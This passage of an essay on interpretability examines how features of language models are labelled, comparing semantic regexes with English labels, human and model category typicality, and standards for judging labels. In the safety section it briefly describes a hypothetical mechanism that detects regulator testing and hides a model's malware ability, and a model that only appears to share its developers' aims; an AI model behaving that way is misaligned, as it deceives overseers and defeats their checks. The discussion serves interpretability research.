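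Semantic regexes are also more consistent. Boggust and colleagues took five features from each layer of GPT-2 and labelled each one five times from different samples of text. The regex method produced identical labels 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for token-act-pair and 0 per cent for max-acts. Consistent labels are useful for finding features that do the same job. Two Gemma features in different layers both fire on "Advertisement". Their English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

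A method could produce the same wrong label every time, so consistency does not show that the labels are accurate. Even with the regexes, the labels differed in two thirds of the comparisons. Some of the differing labels may have meant the same thing, since the language allows more than one way to write it.

Because a regex has countable parts, Boggust and colleagues could also compare layers of a model. They labelled 1,000 features per layer and found that in later layers, labels had more parts on average, lexemes were less common and fields were more common. They take this as evidence that features become more complex and abstract deeper in the model, which agrees with earlier research using other methods.

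Judging a feature's complexity from its label is slightly risky, because a label can also grow long when the labelling model fails to find a pattern. One regex listed alternatives including "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all in the context "syntax". Apart from that context, the regex is precise, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what to expect next. Smith and Medin would have recognised it as a list of instances written as a definition.

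### The user study

To test whether people understand the labels, the researchers recruited 24 AI experts from their own institution. Each expert saw three features with regex labels and three others with max-acts labels. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss, so a high score meant the person knew roughly which phrases would activate the feature and which would not.

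On 9 of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the regex as with the English label. One feature fired on phrases like "expected to", and its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation of future events. One participant relied on this detail and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the feature fired strongly on it. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, omitted this misleading detail. Another feature fired on times followed by "p.m.", and its English label mentioned hours in the "p.m." format. One person took this to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m.", while everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included it.

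English labels did better when their extra words added useful detail. For example, one feature for days of the week fired strongly only when the day appeared in a full sentence. Participants who saw `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which made the feature fire weakly. The English label mentioned "specific events", which led people to write longer phrases.

About six people worked with each label, and Boggust and colleagues present the study as a source of qualitative insight, not a measurement of reliability. They chose features for which both labels were accurate. This separates the effect of wording from the effect of error, but the result applies only to labels that are already accurate. Within those limits, the "p.m." case is good evidence that a symbol can remove a misunderstanding. The notation may not have been necessary, since "a time followed by the letters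 p.m." would probably have worked too.

### Who decides what counts as a color?

A symbol matches an exact, or nearly exact, set of strings. Boggust and colleagues left open whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit", but one rule about capitals would settle that for every symbol. Lexemes are almost as precise, although someone would have to decide whether "colorless" is a form of "color".

No such rule settles what counts as `[:field color:]`. "Red" belongs and "Tuesday" doesn't, but "transparent", "blonde", and "gold" in "gold medal" are unclear. Whoever applies the label has to decide. In the tests, GPT-4o-mini applied the labels, on settings that let its answers vary between runs. Contexts have the same problem, because someone has to judge whether a passage about a trade union is in the context of politics. So we can always tell how the parts of a label fit together, but much of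 the vocabulary is as vague as the English words inside the brackets.

Fields can also be ambiguous. Under the instructions, a field matches a phrase and its "semantic variants". The examples for `[:field run:]` are "jog" and "sprint", which are close to "run" in meaning, but the examples for `[:field color:]` are kinds of colour. Boggust and colleagues found a feature labelled `[:field musician:]` that fires on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift. A reader could reasonably expect it to fire on "guitarist". They suggest extending the language to allow `[:field musician.name:]`, which would clear up this confusion but not doubts about who is a musician.

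Definitions had a similar problem, because they ended in primitives that nobody had defined. The problem was worse for definitions because the definitional theory had to explain how concepts connect to the world. The reader of a label already has the concept of a colour, so the label only needs to pick out that concept. Undefined terms in a label are a problem only if readers apply them differently.

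Huang, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions*, show what it would take to make such terms exact. They study a separate but similar language for searching text, in which an ordinary pattern $r$ can be combined with a question $q$:

$$[\![\, r \wedge \langle q \rangle \,]\!] = \{\, w \in [\![ r ]\!] : O(q, w) = \text{true} \,\}$$

The left side is the set of strings that fit the combined expression. A string $w$ is in the set if it fits $r$ and an outside source $O$, which Huang, Amini and colleagues call an oracle, answers yes to $q$ about $w$. To find passwords left in computer code, for example, $r$ could describe any text in quotation marks and $q$ could ask whether the text looks like a password. The definition works only if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Language models don't, so the researchers set the randomness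 to zero, store every answer and reuse it.

We could treat `[:field color:]` in the same way. If the model first classified "blonde" as a colour, we would store that answer and count "blonde" from then on. The label would then have a sharp boundary, but the boundary would come from the model's stored answers rather than from the word "color". Another model might produce a different boundary, and a person reading the label would not know where either one was.

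Some questions have better oracles. Huang, Amini and colleagues mention looking up whether an internet domain exists, and one could check a list of prizewinners to see who has won a Turing Award. So a field is not always vague. A simple program could check `[:field Capitalized Word:]`, one of Boggust and colleagues' examples.

### Is it enough to know where the vagueness is?

A defender of semantic regexes can accept all this and still say that the language improves on English by limiting vagueness to named parts of a label. In `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, people may disagree about what counts as a time, but the pattern clearly requires "p.m." to follow it. If two people disagree about whether a text matches, they can find the field they interpret differently and perhaps replace it with a list. With an English label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is hard even to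 say what would settle the disagreement.

This reply is good when a label consists mostly of symbols, but much weaker for `[:field human rights legislation:]`, which the labelling model is given as an example to follow. That label is just an English phrase in brackets, and the brackets add nothing to it. Fields become more common in later layers, so the language helps least with the most abstract features. It does help, but unevenly, and largely by making the writer choose between a word, its forms and a category, which a careful writer could also do in English.

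Labels could also be written without any fields. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, used ordinary regular expressions because they needed labels that a program could apply very quickly. They sorted the 16,384 features of a Gemma autoencoder into 128 groups and had a language model write a regular expression for each group, then revise it to match the group's activity more closely. They told the language model to look for punctuation, capital letters and formal notation, and not to copy lists of words on a topic.

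Lu and colleagues used the results to decide which of several language models should answer a question. Their accuracy averaged 76.43 per cent, about the same as the best method that used a neural network to read the question (76.41 per cent) and higher than always choosing the best single model (73.50 per cent). So labels with exact extensions can be good enough for a particular job. But success at this job doesn't show that a pattern of capitals and brackets describes what a group of features responds to, and such patterns can't describe most of what we wanted to describe, such as a feature for protests or human rights law.

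### What a near tie can tell us

Writing feature labels in a more precise language did not raise their scores, so either vague wording is not the main reason labels fail or the tests could not detect the improvement. Both seem to be partly true.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether common measures can detect bad labels. They took correct labels and made them too broad by randomly doubling the number of inputs that counted as fitting. A good measure should then give a lower score. Balanced accuracy, the measure behind detection and fuzzing, fell noticeably in only 54 per cent of cases, and the kind of measure behind responsiveness did so in 59 per cent.

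Balanced accuracy can be high for a label that is too broad because most features rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts in a million, and a label covers those and 1,000 others. The label's precision is 0.5. But it covers all of the firing texts and leaves out 99.9 per cent of the rest, and balanced accuracy is the average of those two shares, 0.9995. Purity uses a measure that passed this check, but Oikarinen and colleagues also found that a good measure can fail when half of the test texts are ones on which the feature is most active. Boggust and colleagues' samples included weaker activity too, but they were half firing texts and half random ones, so purity may still be high for many labels that are too broad.

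Clarity is more informative because it penalises labels that are too broad. The regexes scored 0.57 and max-acts 0.58, both far below the perfect score of 1. This is the best evidence that the form of the labels was not the main obstacle. A labelling model that has seen only texts on which a feature fires can misjudge where the feature stops firing, whichever language it writes the label in. The evidence is not conclusive, since the regexes might have gained from precision and lost as much because the model was new to the language.

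We can learn very little about vagueness from these tests. For responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, the judging model rated each text 0, 1 or 2, where 1 meant that the text expressed the concept "vaguely or partially". The researchers then discarded every text rated 1, as the method they were following requires. A vague label and a precise one would be most likely to differ on the discarded texts. To compare how vague the two languages are, someone would have to keep those texts and have several readers judge each one twice, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with bookends.

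## "Bird" inside a language model

A feature's label may be a single everyday word, such as "bird". Readers will interpret it using their own concept of a bird, so they will expect the feature to fire on robins and may be less sure about penguins, which are less typical birds. But a language model learned the word from text and may group things differently. We therefore need to know whether a model's categories have roughly the same members as ours, and whether it treats the same members as more typical than others.

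### Sorting items into categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people. They combined two sets of Rosch's typicality ratings from the 1970s with McCloskey and Glucksberg's from the same decade, for a total of 1,049 items, each listed under a category such as bird or furniture. They tested more than 40 models. Most were decoders, which predict the next word of a text, like the models behind chatbots. A few were encoders, such as BERT, which represent a text without continuing it. They also included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older collections of word vectors that give each word one fixed list of numbers.

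Shani and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations for the items fall into human categories. For each item, they took the activations from the input layer, where the model has not yet processed any context, and from the later layers as the model read a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then sorted the items using k-means, a standard method that is given the number of groups but not their names, and forms groups whose members lie close to a common centre. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

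All the models did better than chance. The score in each model's best layer was typically about 0.55. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

The figures for the input layer are less convincing. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45, but their results on the three datasets are much lower, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for the largest Llama models. A later replication, described below, found scores of 0.06 to 0.12 at the input layer and 0.30 to 0.49 at the best layer. So models seem to partly recover human categories, but mainly after they have processed the word in a sentence.

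Shani and colleagues describe this as agreement about category boundaries, which could suggest more than they tested. Each item has one correct group, so the test can't show whether a model's answers about bookends would vary as the Princeton students' did. It may also penalise a sensible answer. One of Rosch's lists includes the bat as a very poor example of a bird. If the comparison counts the bat as a bird, a model that kept it apart from the birds would score lower. The result is better evidence about clear cases, such as whether robins belong with sparrows or with sofas.

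### Ranking robins above penguins

The second test was about typicality. If a model's categories are graded like ours, its activations for "robin" should be closer to those for "bird" than its activations for "penguin" are. Shani and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They ranked the items by how close they were to the name of their category and compared the ranking with people's typicality ratings.

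The rankings had little in common. These are the correlations for the input layer of three systems:

| System | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Word2Vec dates from 2013 and is far simpler than Llama. The correlations were generally even weaker in the layers that sorted the items best. For BERT-large, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.15 in those layers.

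The sign of these correlations is ambiguous. According to the notes to the results, a higher human score means a less typical item, so a positive correlation would mean disagreement. But Shani and colleagues treat positive values as agreement in their discussion, so they probably reversed the scores first. The ambiguity matters little for most of the decoders, because their correlations are close to zero either way.

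A low correlation shows that closeness to the word "bird" is a poor guide to typicality, but the model could still have information about how typical each bird is. A word's activations represent many things besides its meaning, including its grammar and the words likely to come next, and any of these could bring "penguin" closer to "bird" or move "robin" further away.

### The argument about compression

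Shani and colleagues explain the difference by what they think people and models are each good at. A category saves effort by letting us treat many things alike, but we lose the differences between them. They measure this trade-off with a score that adds two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + D$$

Here $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and $D$ is the average squared distance between the items and the centres of their groups. If eight items each have their own group, $I(X;C)$ is 3 bits and $D$ is zero. If all eight are in one group, $I(X;C)$ is zero and $D$ is at its largest. If they are in two groups of four, $I(X;C)$ is 1 bit and $D$ is whatever distance remains within the groups. A lower total means a more efficient grouping.

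The groups derived from the models had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

However, the comparison favours the models, because $D$ is based on distances between a model's activations, and k-means is designed to find groups that make those distances small. Human categories weren't formed that way, so we would expect them to score worse even if people and models were equally inclined to compress. Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the score and performance on a general knowledge test in 13 models. Their two findings about agreement with people don't depend on whether models are more inclined to compress, and they matter more for feature labels.

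### Overlapping sets of features

Activations mix many things, and sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate them, so the human gradient may be there but only become visible after the separation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated both tests with the sets of features active on each word.

They measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between their sets:

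$$s(w, w') = \frac{|S(w) \cap S(w')|}{|S(w) \cup S(w')|}$$

$S(w)$ is the set of features that fire on the word $w$ in the sentence "This is a $w$." The top of the fraction counts the features that fire on both words, and the bottom counts those that fire on at least one. Suppose 40 features fire on "robin", 40 fire on "bird", and 16 of these fire on both. Then 64 different features fire, and the overlap is 16/64, or 0.25. If the model's gradient were like ours, "penguin" would overlap less with "bird" than "robin" does.

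Bolik and colleagues' main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google, and an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Sorting items by their features recovered human categories slightly less well (best score 0.42) than sorting them by the original activations (0.47). The same was true of most other models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was larger, 0.30 against 0.43. In the three largest Gemma models, some sets of features did better than the activations, by at most 0.05.

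The features were no better at ranking typical items above untypical ones. For most categories, the correlation between the overlaps and people's ratings was close to zero and could be positive or negative. Crimes were an exception in the input-layer test. Some of their correlations were strong, but whether they were positive or negative depended on the model. The overlaps followed the model's own similarities much more closely. Two words with similar original activations usually shared many features.

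So separating the activations into features did not reveal a human gradient. But this test compares sets of features, and a label describes a single feature. Dozens of features may fire on "robin", and most of them may have nothing to do with birds. The overlap gives them all the same weight and records only whether each one fires, not how strongly. If one feature had a value of 9 on "robin" and 3 on "penguin", it would be graded in the way a reader of the label "bird" might expect, but this test would not detect the difference.

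A fixed sentence also gives a word very little context. "This is a bat" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and nothing in the sentence shows which. Shani and colleagues found that most of their items have only one or two meanings, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole result. But people who rate a robin know that the question is about birds, while the model's input, "This is a robin", doesn't mention the category.

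### The yellow shovel

Bolik and colleagues then asked what happens to a word's features when an adjective comes before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, just as a pet fish is still a fish. If features stood for separate concepts that combine in a simple way, "yellow shovel" would keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

They took 200 nouns and gave each up to five adjectives, describing things such as colour, size and condition. They always looked at the features active on the noun itself. A model like Gemma reads from left to right, so it has already processed "yellow" when it reaches "shovel". The rate of loss is

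$$R = \frac{\text{features that fire on the bare noun but not on the noun after its adjectives}}{\text{features that fire on the bare noun}}$$

If 80 features fire on "shovel" and 28 of these do not fire on it after "yellow", the rate is 28/80, or 0.35.

The rate was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It rose with each adjective, although the first usually had the largest effect. It was also generally higher in later layers, where it levelled off at around 50 per cent with a single adjective. Larger Gemma models and models from other families showed broadly similar losses.

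Bolik and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial activations, which they built by adding together known directions. When two of these directions occurred together, a sufficiently large autoencoder mostly used the same features it had used for each one alone. The features of a real model evidently do not combine so neatly.

Some loss would be reasonable, since "yellow" might change what else we expect of a shovel, as "wooden" does for a spoon. If a feature for grey metal tools fires on "shovel", it should perhaps not fire on "yellow shovel". But it is hard to believe that half of what a model represents about a shovel depends on nobody mentioning its colour.

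Other lost features may not concern shovels. A feature might fire on any noun that comes directly after "a", so adding "yellow" before the noun would stop it from firing. A second adjective would then make no difference to the feature, which would fit the finding that the first adjective usually has the largest effect. Bolik and colleagues similarly suggest that the largest change is from a bare noun to a noun with a description.

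They also looked for the lost features in earlier layers, by applying the autoencoder from the layer where a feature had disappeared to those layers' activations. In the small Gemma model, up to about 60 per cent of the features lost in the middle layers had already fired in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. So a model may represent something about the shovel at one stage and no longer represent it in the same place at the next. Most of these features had fallen only to around the threshold for firing. When a feature is counted as either on or off, a small change in its value can look like a complete loss.

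Feature absorption might explain some of the losses, if "yellow shovel" activates a more specific feature in place of a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because they found similar losses with Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption. This is weak evidence, since they used Matryoshka autoencoders only for Gemma models and other designs only for other models, so we can't tell whether a different design would have lost more features on Gemma. Also, for GPT-2 they used top-k autoencoders, in which some features must drop out whenever new ones come in.

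The rate counts every feature alike, so we can't tell from it how often a feature for shovels in general is lost. But it is a reason to test for this. Someone who had seen a feature fire on "This is a shovel" might label it "shovel". That label would be too broad, as "the name Tom" was, if the feature stopped firing whenever an adjective came before the noun.

### Studies that find closer agreement

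Other researchers have found that models are much more like people, usually by giving them more context or asking them directly. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions instead of single words. The description for the moon, for instance, might be "Earth's natural satellite". Before each description they put examples of other descriptions, each followed by the right word, so that the model would name the thing described. With 24 examples, LLaMA3-70B produced exactly the right word 89 per cent of the time.

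They then took the activations from the point where the model was about to name the thing, and used them to predict people's judgments. They put 91 per cent of items in the right category by comparing each item with a prototype of each category. This task is easier than Shani and colleagues' first test, because the categories are known in advance, but older word vectors got only 78 per cent right on it.

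Xu and colleagues also tested gradients directly, though not typicality. People had rated members of various categories on particular scales, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 combinations of a category and a scale, the median correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings was 0.82. The model did less well when people had to choose the odd one out of three pictured objects. It predicted 52 per cent of their choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and a limit of about 68 per cent set by differences between people. Its predictions were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture, which a model trained only on text can't see.

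These results are compatible with those of Shani and of Bolik. A model can represent a cheetah's speed and size without placing "cheetah" near "animal" in proportion to how typical people find it. But Xu and colleagues' results show that the bare-word tests can miss a lot of human-like structure, so those tests don't establish that models have only crude categories.

A language model's ratings of how typical something is of its category can be fairly similar to people's. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Heyman and Heyman found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 between ChatGPT's typicality ratings and people's. An earlier study, which tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport", found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41.

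Pedrotti and colleagues' own results were less encouraging. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as kinds of dog, and asked eight models to do the same. At most a quarter of the examples that came most readily to people were also among the models' top examples. For dogs, people's first five included the dachshund and the chihuahua, while one model's included the beagle and the Siberian husky instead. The models were also asked to pick which of two examples people thought of most readily, when the other was the one they thought of least readily. The best model was right 73 per cent of the time for the categories with the fewest examples, but only 61 per cent for those with the most. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. These categories are narrower than birds or furniture, and the first examples people think of are not always the ones they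 would rate as most typical, so the results may understate the agreement on ordinary categories.

Models can also distinguish what is characteristic of a kind from what is merely common in it. People accept "Ducks lay eggs" although only adult females do. They also regard laying eggs as more characteristic of ducks than having a radio is of cars, although radios are common in cars. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared twelve models' ratings with people's on seven types of such sentences, and nine ranked the types much as people did. This is good evidence that the models' answers reflect more than how often an attribute occurs, but a ranking of seven types is much coarser than a ranking of individual birds.

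People and models agree less about events. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), both judged which events were typical in a given situation. Agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4, when it reasoned step by step first, was the only one of 28 combinations of model and prompt to score above 0.4 for both typical and untypical events.

A model can also give ratings similar to people's while organising the items differently. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of sentences usually correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90, but that models agreed with people much less about which sentences were similar to each other. The sentences were mostly figures of speech, so the finding may not hold for birds. Still, it suggests that a model could give human-like answers about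 robins and penguins even if its activations were not arranged in the human order. The arrangement matters more than the answers for a feature's label, because the label describes when the feature is active inside the model.

### Reading "bird" as a label

If someone tells you there is a bird in the kitchen, you look for something like a sparrow. The vague word works because you both largely agree on the clear cases and on which birds are more typical. People's judgments of typicality differ and change with the situation, but the agreement is usually good enough, and when it isn't, you can ask what kind of bird it is.

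A one-word label relies on the same agreement between a person and a network. Some evidence suggests that they agree on the clear cases. Models partly recover human categories from words alone, and do much better with more context. A feature labelled "bird" might still miss some birds, as the feature for S missed "short", but models generally seem to represent robins as more like sparrows than like sofas.

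We have much less reason to assume that they share the gradient. Neither Shani's nor Bolik's results support inferring from the label "bird" that a feature will have high values on robins and lower values on penguins, or that any mistakes it makes will involve penguins, though they don't rule this out for a particular feature. The gradient could even run the other way. If an autoencoder had a separate feature for robins but none for penguins, absorption could weaken the general bird feature on robins and leave it at full strength on penguins.

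The label "bird" might still correctly describe which inputs make such a feature fire, but a person who used the label to guess where the feature would be weak would be wrong.

This limits how far the vagueness of human concepts can excuse a vague label. "Furniture" has no sharp boundary, but people use the word successfully because they share most of what it leaves unstated. A researcher who labels a feature "furniture" can't assume that the feature matches this shared understanding. The researcher has to measure how closely the feature follows the human concept, both in its clear cases and in its gradient, and the result may differ for birds and for crimes.

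## What a feature label should be required to do

People manage very well with words like "furniture" and "bird" that nobody can define, so it may seem unfair to complain when the label of a machine feature is no more precise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most human concepts have no definition.
2. People understand these concepts and use them well.
3. Therefore, something can be intelligible without a definition.
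4. Therefore, the lack of a definition cannot by itself make a machine feature unintelligible.

A label is something a researcher writes down, so a critic of vague labels must be asking for a definition that somebody can state. Nobody has stated a good one for "furniture", and people understand the word anyway. The argument therefore doesn't need the stronger opening premise, which someone could reject because people may know a definition of "furniture" that they can't put into words.

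People use these concepts well for most everyday purposes, mainly because most of the things they talk about are clear cases. But "game" would have worked much less well for Manser's puritans, who had to decide exactly which pastimes to ban.

The conclusion is sound, but it removes only one reason for calling a feature unintelligible. Others remain, such as that nobody can predict where the feature will fire. The conclusion also justifies only vague labels, not wrong ones. Calling a cucumber furniture is a mistake, even though "furniture" has no definition. Similarly, the label "the name Tom" is wrong if the feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello".

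Vagueness may be harder to excuse in a label than in conversation. Every feature has an exact condition for firing, which most human concepts seem to lack. A researcher who misunderstands a feature also can't rely on being corrected, as a listener often can in conversation, and people may have to rely on the feature's label when they decide whether a system is safe.

### The exact condition in the weights

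A feature's weights and offset determine exactly when it fires. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes the inputs on which it fires as a region in the space of activations. In the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder, this region lies on one side of a flat boundary. In a top-k autoencoder, whether the feature fires also depends on the other features, but the condition is just as exact.

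A feature has a necessary and sufficient condition for firing, so any vagueness is in its label rather than in the feature itself. When a student hesitates over whether bookends are furniture, there may be nothing further to find out. But if a feature is labeled "furniture" and we are unsure whether it fires on a text about bookends, we can run the text through the model and see.

A person's answer about bookends probably also has an exact cause, in the state of that person's brain, and a defender of vague labels could point this out. But the student's brain may produce a different answer next month. A feature's weights stay the same after training, so it has the same value whenever the same text goes through the same model.

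But the exact condition is less useful than it sounds, because it applies to a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which nobody can read as a description. It also doesn't sharply separate furniture from everything else. The word "bookends" produces different activations in different sentences, so the feature may fire on it in one and not in another. A label translates the condition into English, and there may be no short English phrase that covers exactly the same cases.

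Anyone with access to the model can check what a feature does on a given text, so it is unreasonable to treat a label's errors as a matter of opinion. But having the weights doesn't make it reasonable to demand an exact label.

### Correcting misunderstandings

Vague words work partly because people can clear up misunderstandings as they arise. If a friend asks you to bring in the garden furniture, you can ask whether that includes the parasol. If you don't ask and leave the parasol out in the rain, your friend will probably notice and tell you.

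Someone who relies on a wrong label may never learn of the mistake. Suppose a researcher uses the feature labeled "English negative contractions" to count how often customers write "can't", "won't" and "don't". The feature fires on "can't", but it didn't fire on the other two in Han and colleagues' tests. The count will be too low, and the researcher won't be able to tell from the number alone.

Researchers can test a feature by writing new sentences and seeing whether it fires. In one respect this is better than questioning a person, because the feature's behaviour doesn't change from one week to the next. But the researchers have to think of the right sentence themselves, whereas a friend who sees that you have misunderstood a word can offer the example you need. Two people can also adjust their use of a word to each other, but a finished feature can't change, so only its label can be adjusted.

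A label therefore has to provide in advance some of the clarification a conversation would provide. One way is to attach examples, including texts that seem to fit but don't make the feature fire. The label "Negative contractions, such as 'can't', but not 'won't' or 'don't'" is untidy, but it would have kept the researcher from getting the wrong count. Wittgenstein thought we explain games in a similar way, by giving examples, but here the learner also needs examples of what doesn't count.

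### Decisions about safety

The harm from misunderstanding a label depends on how someone uses it. Barez and colleagues argue that safety methods based on a model's behaviour are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Researchers hope to find such failures by looking inside the model. If they succeed, developers could rely partly on a label when deciding whether to release a system.

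*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes three hypothetical mechanisms in a model. One detects when regulators are testing the model and hides the model's ability to write malicious software. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone who reports chest pain and difficulty breathing, and tells them to seek emergency care. All three conceal information the model has, so a researcher might give them the same label, such as "conceals information".

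That label would be accurate, and it might be good enough for someone exploring the model, but it would be dangerously broad for someone deciding what to remove. Williams and colleagues think developers should remove the mechanism that deceives regulators and keep the other two. As Wittgenstein said of measurements, whether a description is exact enough depends on its purpose, and deciding what to remove requires a more exact description than most labels now provide.

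### What different standards would pass and fail

If it is unreasonable to require a definition for every label, researchers need another standard. Several are possible, and some labels meet one but not another.

| Standard | A label it would pass | A label it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A correct definition | "'Tom' after 'Hello'" | "Furniture", however closely the feature follows the word |
| Prediction of firing on random texts | "Furniture", but also "the name Tom" | "Shipping and trade", if the feature fires on "support" |
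| Prediction of firing strength | "Bird", if values are higher on robins than on penguins | "Bird", if values are higher on penguins |
| Separation from close non-firing cases | "'Tom' after 'Hello'" | "The name Tom" |
| Prediction of what changing the feature does | "Blue things", if suppressing the feature makes the model write less about them | "Blue things", if suppressing it has no such effect |
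| Agreement as good as that between people | "Furniture", if only texts like those about bookends cause trouble | "Furniture", if the feature misses many chairs |

If a label had to be a definition, a single counterexample could refute it. But this requirement would rule out the label "furniture" even for a feature that follows the human concept perfectly, because the label can't be more precise than the word. It would also lead researchers to prefer features for spelling and punctuation, which are easy to define, over features for subjects such as protests or human rights.

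Predicting when a feature fires is a better aim, because a vague label can still support good predictions. If someone plans to use a high value as a sign of something, the label may also need to predict how strongly the feature fires. For example, a feature that fires on every bird but most strongly on penguins would need a longer label than "bird". The difference may not matter to a researcher who only wants to find texts about birds.

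### Three grades of match

For any standard, we need to know which texts it covers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats a concept as the set of inputs that fall under it and distinguishes three ways a feature can match that set.

The weakest requirement is detection, which means that the feature fires on all but a negligible share of the concept's members. A feature that fires on every text about furniture detects furniture, even if it also fires on every text about birds.

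Separation also requires the feature not to fire on anything else in the data. We can measure how far it falls short by the share of inputs on which the concept and the feature disagree:

$$e_{\text{sep}} = \mu\big((C \setminus \theta) \cup (\theta \setminus C)\big)$$

$C$ is the set of inputs that fall under the concept, $\theta$ is the set on which the feature fires, and $\mu$ measures a set's share of the data. If 100 texts out of 1,000 are about furniture, and the feature fires on 90 of them and on 20 others, it misclassifies 30 texts (10 missed and 20 wrongly included), so the error is 3 per cent.

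A small separation error can be misleading when the concept is rare. In the invented collection of 10 million passages, the label "the name Tom" was wrong about nearly every Tom, but its separation error would be only about 0.1 per cent.

Approximation extends the comparison from the data to the whole space of possible activations. If every Tom in the data happens to follow "Hello", the feature separates Toms perfectly from everything else there, but it would not fire on a Tom in a new kind of sentence. Smith and Medin's example of a bare ring finger fails as a definition of a bachelor for the same reason. It might be true of every actual bachelor, but not of every possible one.

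To measure approximation, researchers must decide how much weight to give each part of the space. If they give other Toms no weight, the test won't detect the fault. If they give little weight to the kinds of input in the data, a feature can have a small approximation error and still do badly on the data, so the test that sounds stricter is not always harder to pass.

In the paper, all three grades can also apply to several features that fire together, which some concepts require. In an artificial dataset with two activations, one cluster of points was surrounded by other clusters. A single flat boundary can't enclose such a cluster, but several can. The F1 score was 0.405 with one feature and 0.887 with seven features that all had to fire. A label may therefore describe what several features pick out jointly, even if it describes each one poorly.

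The researchers also looked for first-letter features in 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70 per cent of the words and fragments beginning with it. Only 5 per cent of these features matched their letter closely. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", where the letter comes later. A rule describing that feature scored 0.93 on held-out examples, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

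These grades are limited as standards for labels because they treat a human concept as a set with exact members, so bookends must either count as furniture or not. That is harmless for first letters, but with everyday words a feature can be marked wrong on cases where it is unclear whether the concept applies.

### Close cases that don't make the feature fire

The result for "b" suggests that labels need harder tests than random text provides. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) included a harder test in its comparison of labels across eight models. One language model labelled each feature, and another used the label to judge whether the feature would fire at a marked point in new passages.

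The easier test compared passages on which the feature fired with random ones on which it didn't. For the harder test, Delisle and Tan replaced the random passages with ones on which the feature didn't fire but a similar one did. They counted two features as similar if the decoder adds nearly the same direction to the activations when either fires.

This way of choosing passages should find some cases of absorption. In the simplified example, the directions of the "short" and S features had a cosine of about 0.71, which is high for two features. A passage containing "short" could therefore easily appear in the harder test, and a judge using the label "words beginning with S" would wrongly predict that the S feature is active on that word.

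Delisle and Tan scored the labels by the chance that the judge rates a passage where the feature fires above one where it doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. For randomly chosen features of Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.83 with random passages and 0.71 with the harder ones. Over all eight models, the averages were 0.79 and 0.68, so the labels lost more than a third of their advantage over guessing. When the two language models swapped roles, scores again fell in every model.

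The labels may not be responsible for all of this drop. These were top-k autoencoders, so some features may have been inactive only because others had larger values. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that this often happened in one top-k autoencoder when the feature for S failed to activate on an S word. It is likely to happen in passages where similar features are active, and nobody could predict it from a description of the text.

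The harder test can also miss a fault, since it would catch the label "the name Tom" only if a similar feature fires on the other Toms. Huang and colleagues' method of writing new sentences that fit the label doesn't depend on such a feature, so the two tests work best together. Delisle and Tan asked only whether a feature fires, not how strongly. A close case that makes the feature fire weakly would be a good test of a label that is supposed to predict strength.

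Of the standards so far, requiring a label to distinguish between close cases seems the most useful addition to ordinary scoring. It doesn't penalize a vague label where people agree on whether the label applies, and it shows when a precise label is too broad.

### What changing a feature does

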